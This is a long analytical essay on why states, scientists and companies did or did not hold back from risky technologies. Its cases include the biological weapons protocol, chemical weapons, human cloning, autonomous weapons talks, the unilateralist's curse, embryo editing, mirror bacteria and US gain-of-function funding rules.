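American drug companies had lobbied against random visits for years. Their trade association, PhRMA, feared that inspectors would take trade secrets. Microbes reproduce, so a few stolen cells might let a competitor make a product, and even the settings on a fermentation tank can be valuable. Russian officials had already visited Pfizer plants in 1994 under a separate agreement with the United States and Britain. That agreement was supposed to open suspicious Russian sites to inspection, but it never gave Western inspectors access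 to Russia's military laboratories.

To protect companies' trade secrets, Tóth's draft would have let the country receiving a random visit decide how much the visitors could see. This also made the visits less likely to find anything, so each concession to companies strengthened the American argument that the protocol would not work.

The drug industry was probably not the decisive influence. The European Union backed the protocol despite having large drug companies, and practice inspections in Britain and elsewhere had suggested that inspections need not expose a site's secrets. The American government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that US agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial parts, and had planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, but other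 countries might well have disagreed.

The American refusal ended the talks because they ran by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a report by the researcher Richard Guthrie, argues that the work could have continued without that rule, as several delegates wanted at the time. Inspections would then have covered the remaining countries but not the American biotechnology industry, the largest in the world.

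Better inspection methods would have addressed many of Mahley's objections. The protocol's failure illustrates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and protecting secrets. But countries judged this trade-off differently because their priorities differed. The Bush administration gave more weight to secrecy than most of its allies did, and it was generally sceptical of arms control treaties.

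### What the chemical industry did differently

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Companies must declare their production of certain chemicals and admit inspectors. The American chemical industry supported these requirements. Its trade association helped governments write the inspection rules, and its members hosted trial inspections.

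The industry wanted to dissociate itself from poison gas, and it also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty. Members have to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the ozone treaty had already included a similar rule. The association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not ratify. In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

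In the table above, a rule like this lowers C's payoff from staying out. If exclusion lowers it by 3, C does better by accepting inspections, at −2, than by refusing them. The rule works only if enough countries join that losing their trade would hurt C.

Chemical weapons were also easier to reach agreement on. A military stockpile of nerve gas requires tonnes of recognisable ingredients, whereas a biological programme can grow what it needs from a small sample in ordinary equipment. Chemical companies therefore had less to fear from inspections, and inspectors had a better chance of finding something. These differences make it hard to say how much more industry support would have helped the biological protocol.

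The least willing state still got its way on some points. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. By July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons despite inspections.

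### The biological talks in 2026

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. The last five days are due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

By late August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, up from 75 percent in February. They were further from success than these figures suggest. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that no country has to stand by its agreement to any paragraph unless every country accepts the whole report. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had also put off the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and whether the bodies created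 by the report would need consensus for every decision.

The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to help poorer countries use biology peacefully. Many developing countries care most about the second body, and delegates rearranged the text so that the two proposals matched. Each group can therefore withhold what the other wants. In the oldest dispute, which is over exports, countries that sell biological equipment want to decide for themselves what to sell, while buyers want a way to challenge refusals.

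The members would set up another working group on verification, so even a complete success in December would commit them only to more discussion of inspections. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in February they were split over whether every measure had to be legally binding. A country may insist on binding measures alone because it wants strong rules or because it hopes to prevent any, since this demand excludes modest steps that most countries could take now.

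The reluctant states have changed since 2001. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections to the report as a whole. Russia has also limited the treaty's annual meetings to routine business by refusing to approve rules that let observers take part. The position of the United States is unclear. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but in August 2026 American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The United States was also the only country to oppose letting donors other than member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer countries.

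Guthrie thinks "just a few delegations" are holding up progress, a view he checked in conversations with many others who would accept the whole package despite disliking parts of it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

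The disputes over trade and money would remain even if inspections were perfect, so they reflect differing priorities. Distrust matters more in the dispute over verification. As recently as 2024, the US State Department accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, and Russia has accused the United States of running military laboratories abroad. The treaty as it stands gives neither country a way to prove its innocence.

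### Human cloning at the United Nations

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means making an embryo with the genes of an existing person and bringing it to birth. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Scientists can make the same kind of embryo and destroy it within days to obtain stem cells, which can grow into many types of tissue. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to keep this research legal, while the United States, Costa Rica and many largely Catholic countries wanted to ban it too.

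The two groups ranked the possible outcomes roughly as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries against all cloning | Ban on all cloning | No treaty | Ban on reproductive cloning only |
| Countries in favour of research cloning | Ban on reproductive cloning only | No treaty | Ban on all cloning |

Each group preferred no treaty to the other's treaty. Opponents of all cloning rejected a partial ban, arguing that it would amount to approving the creation of embryos for destruction.

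In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put the question off for two years. The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but neither side persuaded the other, and in late 2004 countries turned to an Italian proposal for a declaration instead of a treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, which meant that 44 percent of the UN's 191 members had supported it. The declaration calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments can read that clause as condemning all cloning or only some of it, and the declaration is not binding. Britain, which voted against it, said its own research would continue.

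The Assembly can approve the text of a treaty by majority vote, so no single country had a veto in these talks. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so a total ban would have bound mainly those that already opposed research cloning.

The two sides disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and they let that disagreement prevent a rule on the point they agreed about. Verification had almost nothing to do with this failure, and neither side feared that a rival would gain an advantage by cloning people first.

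Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious movement, announced the birth of one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the claim. Cloning works badly, which partly explains why no cloned child has been confirmed. Scientists in Scotland needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996. In 2018 a Chinese team reported transferring 79 cloned monkey embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two live births. Anyone who tried this with people would need many egg donors and surrogates, and could expect miscarriages and sick babies.

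National laws also deter attempts at reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and in Britain an offender can face ten years in prison. Each country can keep its ban whatever others do, because it loses no wealth or security if a neighbour allows cloning. The payoff from racing alone is also very small. There is little commercial demand, because infertile couples usually have other ways to have a child.

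Restraint on human reproductive cloning has held for more than two decades without a treaty. But it has not been tested by a cheap and safe method of cloning, and the United States still has no federal law that specifically bans the practice. If cloning became safe, countries might still have to rely on national laws, but they would have less reason to fear being left behind than they do with AI.

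### Who wants limits on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus.

Support for new rules has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text. A year later, 76 said so, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Of these, 70 belonged to the treaty, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, had counted 66 treaty members in support only weeks before.

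The table gives the main positions as governments and news reports described them.

| Countries | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed negotiations on a treaty in 2026, to finish within a year |
| Russia | Led the opposition to a binding treaty |
| United States | Would not commit to a binding treaty and proposed five more years of talks |
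| Israel | Rejected binding rules |
| India | Voted against a UN resolution on the subject in 2023 and preferred existing law or national guidelines |
| China | Abstained on that resolution but supported or was open to a new protocol by November 2026 |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| France and Germany | Ready to negotiate in 2025, but reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement in 2026 |

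Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists France and Germany among the 42 countries willing to negotiate on a text in 2025. A year later, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, includes them among the opponents of a binding law. These accounts may both be accurate, since a country can be willing to negotiate on a text without wanting it to become law.

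China may also be giving up less than it appears to by supporting a ban. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they started and that could learn to go beyond what their makers expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a ban defined this way would not cover most of the drones that armies are developing.

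The countries with the most to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons are generally those that make them. Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Gespräche über autonome Waffen enden ohne verbindliche Zusage* (2026) notes that the United States, Russia and Israel, which rejected binding rules, all have large arms industries. Autonomy has also become more valuable militarily. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself is much harder to stop.

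### How the 2026 talks ended

The reluctant countries first weakened the text. In early September a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus after three years of work. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether weapons are predictable and their decisions traceable. Russia and the United States also removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's report *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

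These concessions did not bring agreement in November, when the members held a conference in Geneva to decide what to do next. Russia stalled from the first day. Diplomats told The Guardian that it had not negotiated in good faith, whereas the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. When the conference ended on 21 November, the members had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years.

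The agreed timing was closer to the one year the seven countries wanted than to the five the United States had proposed. The reluctant countries got what they wanted on legal force, since the experts may recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) points out, but don't have to. Russia gave up little by accepting this, because it can still block the result in 2028.

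Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". That is fair compared with the similar conference described in Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2021), which ended without a conclusive agreement. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador and the chair of the biological talks, was less satisfied, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

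Russia has used procedural disputes to delay both sets of talks. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to approve the rules of procedure for the weapons treaty's annual meeting unless they restricted observers, so the members had to meet informally. Under consensus, a reluctant state can use up the time on procedure without having to argue against a proposed treaty rule.

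In Geneva, states disagreed over how long to talk about autonomous weapons, whether the result would be binding, and what the rules should require. The United States, Russia and others wanted to remove traceability, among other things, which would have made it easier to establish afterwards what a weapon had done. A ban would be very hard to verify, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, and an army could change that software in minutes. But a country held back mainly by this problem would be expected to ask for inspections or propose rules that others could check, so distrust was probably not the main cause of the deadlock.

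Differing priorities therefore explain the outcome better than fear does, though fear contributes to them. A government that expects to face autonomous weapons in a war will put a high value on having its own. Good inspections might reduce that fear, but Russia is already gaining experience with these weapons in a war, so by accepting limits it would give up an advantage as well as a precaution.

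Some governments object more to being told to practise restraint than to restraint itself. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour and nine against, including those of the United States, Britain and France. All three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

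### Going ahead without the reluctant states

Supporters of a ban can avoid Russia's veto by leaving the consensus forum. The General Assembly decides by vote, and in October 2026, 163 countries backed a non-binding resolution in one of its committees that called for negotiations. Willing countries could also write their own treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither of those treaties.

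Such treaties can influence countries that stay out. The United States produced no new anti-personnel mines for more than two decades after 1997, although it sent some from its stocks to Ukraine in 2024. But a treaty without the most dangerous states can become too risky for their neighbours. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder still for these countries, because they would be giving up weapons that Russia was already using nearby.

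## How one scientist or company can undo restraint in biotechnology

In biotechnology, a single laboratory can often break a limit that all the others respect, much as one country can block a limit the rest want when a negotiation requires consensus. The laboratory's scientists may not be trying to beat anyone, and they may believe they are doing good.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who could each start a project that would affect everyone. In the paper's model, the actors share a single priority, the common good, and have no reason to race because the project has the same value whoever carries it out. But they form different estimates of whether it would do more good than harm.

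Suppose a project would do harm, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly thinking it would not. If they judge independently, the chance that nobody goes ahead is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, that is 10 percent for one actor, 41 percent for five and 88 percent for 20. The risk rises with the number of actors even though each is no more likely to make a mistake. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

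Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one person's decision was enough, and the animals destroyed large areas of farmland.

p depends on how harmful the project is. In the full model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that at least one actor goes ahead under these assumptions.

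| True value of the project | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The curse is therefore most likely to occur when a project is moderately harmful and reasonable people can disagree about it, because hardly anyone starts a project that is obviously terrible. But the bottom row probably understates the risk, since people sometimes make much larger errors than a bell curve predicts, and some want things that others consider terrible.

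### When actors don't judge independently

Scientists in the same field read the same papers and often had the same teachers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the published evidence is misleading one time in five, and each actor has a 42 percent chance of error when it is misleading and a 2 percent chance when it isn't, the average chance of error is 10 percent. Compared with independent mistakes at the same average rate, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead falls from 41 to 26 percent for five actors, and from 88 to 47 percent for 20. Shared mistakes weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they are harder for colleagues to catch.

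Other departures from the model raise the risk of a mistake. People who think a project is a bad idea rarely acquire the skills to carry it out, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, so the people able to act may be more optimistic than their field as a whole. Money and fame can also tempt an actor to play down a risk. Actors can change their minds too, which gives each of them more chances to err. If five actors each have an independent 10 percent chance of error every year for four years, they are as likely to make at least one mistake as 20 actors who each decide once with the same chance of error.

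### Three remedies and the case against them

The simplest remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This may be slow, and the actors may not know who else could carry out the project. Sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. Even fully informed people may still disagree.

An actor can also correct for the curse without communicating with the others, by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and declined. If good and bad projects are equally common, and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two actors should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. But the actors have to guess how many others there are, and few people reason this carefully about their own fallibility.

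The third remedy is to let somebody else decide. An actor can keep its own opinion but follow the law, an established custom or a vote. If five independent actors each have a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful project, a majority vote would approve it less than 1 percent of the time. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. Even letting the tallest person decide, an example from Bostrom and colleagues, would reduce the risk to 10 percent. But national laws can recreate the problem among countries, because a project banned elsewhere can go ahead in the most permissive country. It is also unclear who should vote, since a project may affect millions of people who could never have carried it out.

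Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a broader objection, that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance.

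Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often contain the problem. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because the drug must go through years of testing before it reaches patients. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, weakly regulated fields, and work with a small chance of extreme disaster, such as flu experiments. The most important factor seems to be whether others can reverse a mistake. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody has been able to undo the release of the rabbits.

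### Recombinant DNA and the race for insulin

In July 1974 a group of prominent American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

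Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case in which scientists overcame the curse by creating a new way to make decisions together. The conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the people calling for the pause were among those best placed to do the experiments. They also asked rivals to wait only about seven months, and no company yet had a product to sell.

Commercial interest grew quickly after that. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules for the scientists it funded. The rules did not bind companies that took no federal money, although some, including the new firm Genentech, said they complied voluntarily.

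Three teams were then trying to make bacteria produce human insulin, which would replace insulin from pigs and cattle. Two of them, at Harvard University and the University of California, San Francisco, planned to use natural human genes, which the rules allowed only under very strict containment. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had also halted some of this work at Harvard for several months. In September 1978 the Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, and failed. The third team, Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope medical centre, used DNA built from chemicals, which the rules treated much more leniently. That month they announced that they had succeeded, and the drug company Eli Lilly had American approval to sell the insulin by 1982.

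Genentech's advantage came partly from its freedom from the NIH rules and partly from its partners' skill at making synthetic DNA, which a university could also have used. The rules gave university scientists more to lose. When the San Francisco team used a tool in 1977 before the NIH had certified it, it had to discard the results and later faced questions in the Senate. Congress considered several bills that would have bound companies too, but passed none.

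The uneven rules did little harm, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. If the danger had been real, the same rules would have shifted the work towards the organisations that regulators knew least about.

### Embryo editing after He Jiankui

Heritable embryo editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twin girls, and a third child followed. He Jiankui had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, which doctors could already prevent by other means.

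He Jiankui's case fits the unilateralist's curse in one respect, because many fertility clinics and gene-editing laboratories together had the necessary skills, and it took only one team to act. But the deliberation that Bostrom and colleagues recommend had already taken place, and He went ahead knowing the result. Ambition was probably at least as important as an honest error about the benefits. Several American scientists had heard of the plan in advance, and some had objected, but none made it public.

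Chinese guidelines already prohibited such pregnancies but set no specific criminal penalty. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Since March 2021 China's criminal law has specifically prohibited implanting edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. Also in 2019, Berg and 17 others from seven countries called for a global moratorium, in which governments would agree not to allow the practice for a fixed period.

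He Jiankui's breach did not set off a race. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans in 2019 to follow him, but Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and no pregnancy followed. Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of another edited child. Other scientists lost nothing when the twins were born, so they had little reason to hurry, and He Jiankui's prison sentence made following him less attractive.

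Investors have since become more interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

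NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and Tie wants to persuade people that the benefits outweigh the risks. In its launch statement, the company promised to do only research, to work only in the United States, and to submit to independent ethical review. A company that argues openly for a change in the law is asking for a collective decision, so it is not behaving like the lone actor in the model.

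Preventive may have had more room to act alone. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of press reports, says that the company raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman and considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says that it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results before it considers clinical trials. But the company will eventually need something to sell, which could make those promises harder to keep.

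The main barrier in American law is also fragile, because Congress has to renew it each year. It is a clause in a spending law that stops regulators from considering trials of edited embryos. A separate clause bars federal money for research that destroys embryos. Private investors therefore pay for much of this work, and the government cannot threaten to withdraw grants from companies that receive none.

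### Why scientists turned against mirror bacteria early

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

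In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the warning came with a 299-page technical report, and several of the scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. The scientists estimated that making a mirror cell was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

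The danger is uncertain because no mirror bacterium exists. One could probably use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria can, and its unusual molecules might make it worse at infecting people. But if it did spread, nobody could recall it, so even a small chance of disaster is a strong reason not to make one.

Agreement came early partly because it required people to give up so little. Mirror molecules can make drugs last longer because the body has trouble breaking them down, but chemists can make useful ones without a living mirror cell. No company depended on creating such a cell, and the few scientists who hoped to do so were giving up a distant goal. Rabitz expects states to disagree most about a technology while it is new, but hardly anyone expected to gain much from this one.

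The signatories' public commitment binds nobody else. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone opposes creating mirror life, but finds that preventing it is harder than this suggests. One difficulty is deciding which research to limit, because some steps towards a mirror cell would also help scientists make mirror drugs. A strict limit would therefore affect useful work and create opponents that a ban on the finished organism does not have. The Straits Times recommends limiting work aimed at mirror life and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, without restricting mirror molecules.

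In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The same month, RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from making mirror life, according to kz24.news's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

Such limits will become harder to maintain as the technology gets cheaper. If five laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 5 percent. With 100 equally careful laboratories, it would be about 63 percent.

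### American limits on pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. The controversial experiments could make a virus more harmful or help it spread more easily. Supporters think these experiments can reveal which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, while critics fear accidents and misuse. The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on this research.

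| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Scientists voluntarily pause some research on H5N1 bird flu |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for some work on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses |
| December 2017 | It lifts the pause and introduces special reviews |
| May 2024 | It announces reviews for a wider range of experiments |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to suspend the most dangerous work and write a stricter policy |
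| July 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |

The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories. It covered every government agency, so a scientist could not avoid it by applying to a different one, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. Agency heads could still exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. In its guidance on the pause, the U.S. government (2014) reported that the NIH had first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The NIH had stopped the relevant work under contracts but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

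*A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) compares those 18 projects with the 1,008 grants that one NIH institute alone had issued in a year. But the pause could set back the scientists involved considerably. KCUR (2014) reported that it had interrupted work on a small-animal model for MERS, which researchers wanted for testing treatments. The government had hoped to finish its review within 12 months but took more than three years to lift the pause.

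The next major change was also late. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines in Trump's order had passed without a policy, and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July. It lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a germ easier to transmit or recreating an extinct one, and bans federal funding for research likely to produce them if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review borderline projects. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research funding for up to five years.

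Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. The American Society for Microbiology thinks it could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply its wording in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

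### What the funding rules leave out

Under the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. An institution that receives federal money must look for dangerous experiments paid for by others and report them each year, so officials should learn about a foundation's project at a large university. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though refusing might hurt its chances of getting government money later. As of November 2026, a working group was still to explore further rules for private work (Jones Day, 2026).

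A separate American law restricts private laboratories too, by controlling who may possess certain dangerous germs regardless of who funds the work. But its list of germs cannot cover in advance every way an ordinary germ could be made harmful. The new policy also permits purely computational work on novel germs unless it involves countries or organisations that the government considers a threat.

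The policy bans federal funding for research in countries of concern and requires foreign partners elsewhere to meet American safety standards, but it only encourages other governments to stop funding such research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists with American affiliations contributed to about half of the publications on gain- and loss-of-function research between 2000 and mid-2022. The other half had no author with an American affiliation, so much of the field may be unaffected by conditions on American grants.

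There is little direct evidence that American limits pushed research to countries with weaker rules, as Shea warned in 2014 that they might. CSET's total covers more than two decades and includes many harmless experiments, so it cannot show whether the work moved. A large shift would have been difficult because the research needs secure laboratories and trained staff. The government also paid for most of the affected work, and a scientist who lost a grant could not easily find a company that expected to profit from a more dangerous flu virus.

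### What made the limits hold or fail

The table compares the four technologies. The ratings are rough judgments.

| | Cost of entry | Expected profit | Capable actors | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low for a well-equipped laboratory | Low in 1974, high by 1978 | Few at first, then many | High in universities, lower in companies |
| Embryo editing | Fairly low for a team with fertility and gene-editing skills | Possibly high if it became legal | Many | Low until a birth |
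| Mirror bacteria | Very high | Low | None yet | Probably high, because the work would take years and unusual materials |
| Risky pathogen research | Moderate to high | Low | Dozens of laboratories or more | Good for public grants, poor for private or secret work |

Cost affects the number of actors, N, and profit affects the chance that each will go ahead. The 1974 pause held while both the number and the chance were low. Within four years, a valuable product had attracted companies, for which the rules were voluntary. Embryo editing may now be at a similar point, although many countries already ban the final step.

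Knowing about dangerous work helps only if people act on what they know. Scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan could have alerted the authorities before the twins were born. In pathogen research, an institution that must report its own dangerous projects has a reason to interpret the definition of "dangerous" narrowly. Outside checks would help with both problems, but only if a regulator has the legal power to stop the work.

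Withholding public grants restrains scientists who depend on them, but it works poorly when investors will replace the money. The American ban on funding mirror organisms should therefore work for now, since few investors have a reason to pay for one. If a company finds a profitable use for a mirror cell, the funding ban will not stop it, and investors who stood to lose money would oppose a law that did. Congress could pass that law more easily today, while there are no investors to compensate.

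## How parties with unequal interests have reached agreement

A party that expects to lose by holding back will usually agree to do so only if others change what it stands to gain or lose. Governments changed these incentives for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and partly for nuclear weapons. But people have also given up many technologies without this, often because nobody wanted them very much.

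### Surveys of technologies that people gave up

AI governance researcher Maas has listed about 160 possible cases in which somebody delayed or abandoned a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay based on this work, Maas argues that such restraint is surprisingly common. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. States have also started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

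Maas suspects that the true number of cases is higher, because projects cancelled early leave few records. But a list like this can also include technologies that weren't good enough. For instance, Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to the masculine image of petrol cars, although weak batteries would explain it at least as well. Maas acknowledges that many of the 160 cases need much more analysis.

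The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them with rough estimates of the value at stake.

| Technology | Estimated value | Main obstacle |
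|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed early experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, especially after accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards, which answer for harm to volunteers but get little credit for speed |

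These sums may overstate the temptation, since the people who could have acted would not have received most of the money. A drug company that finished its vaccine trials a month early would have saved many lives, but it might not have sold many more doses. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names this as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The objection is weaker for geoengineering. If geoengineering costs $10 billion a year and is worth $1 trillion, a country that received 1 percent of the benefit would break even. But most of that benefit is decades away, and the country would face the blame immediately.

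AI companies can capture more of the value of what they make, so they have a stronger reason to continue. Climate scientists kept geoengineering research small for decades by treating the subject as taboo. After the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI research is already a large field, so a taboo on it would threaten many thousands of existing careers.

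Neither survey can show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers searched for cases of restraint. 160 successes would be impressive if people had tried to hold back 200 technologies, but would suggest that restraint nearly always fails if they had tried with 20,000.

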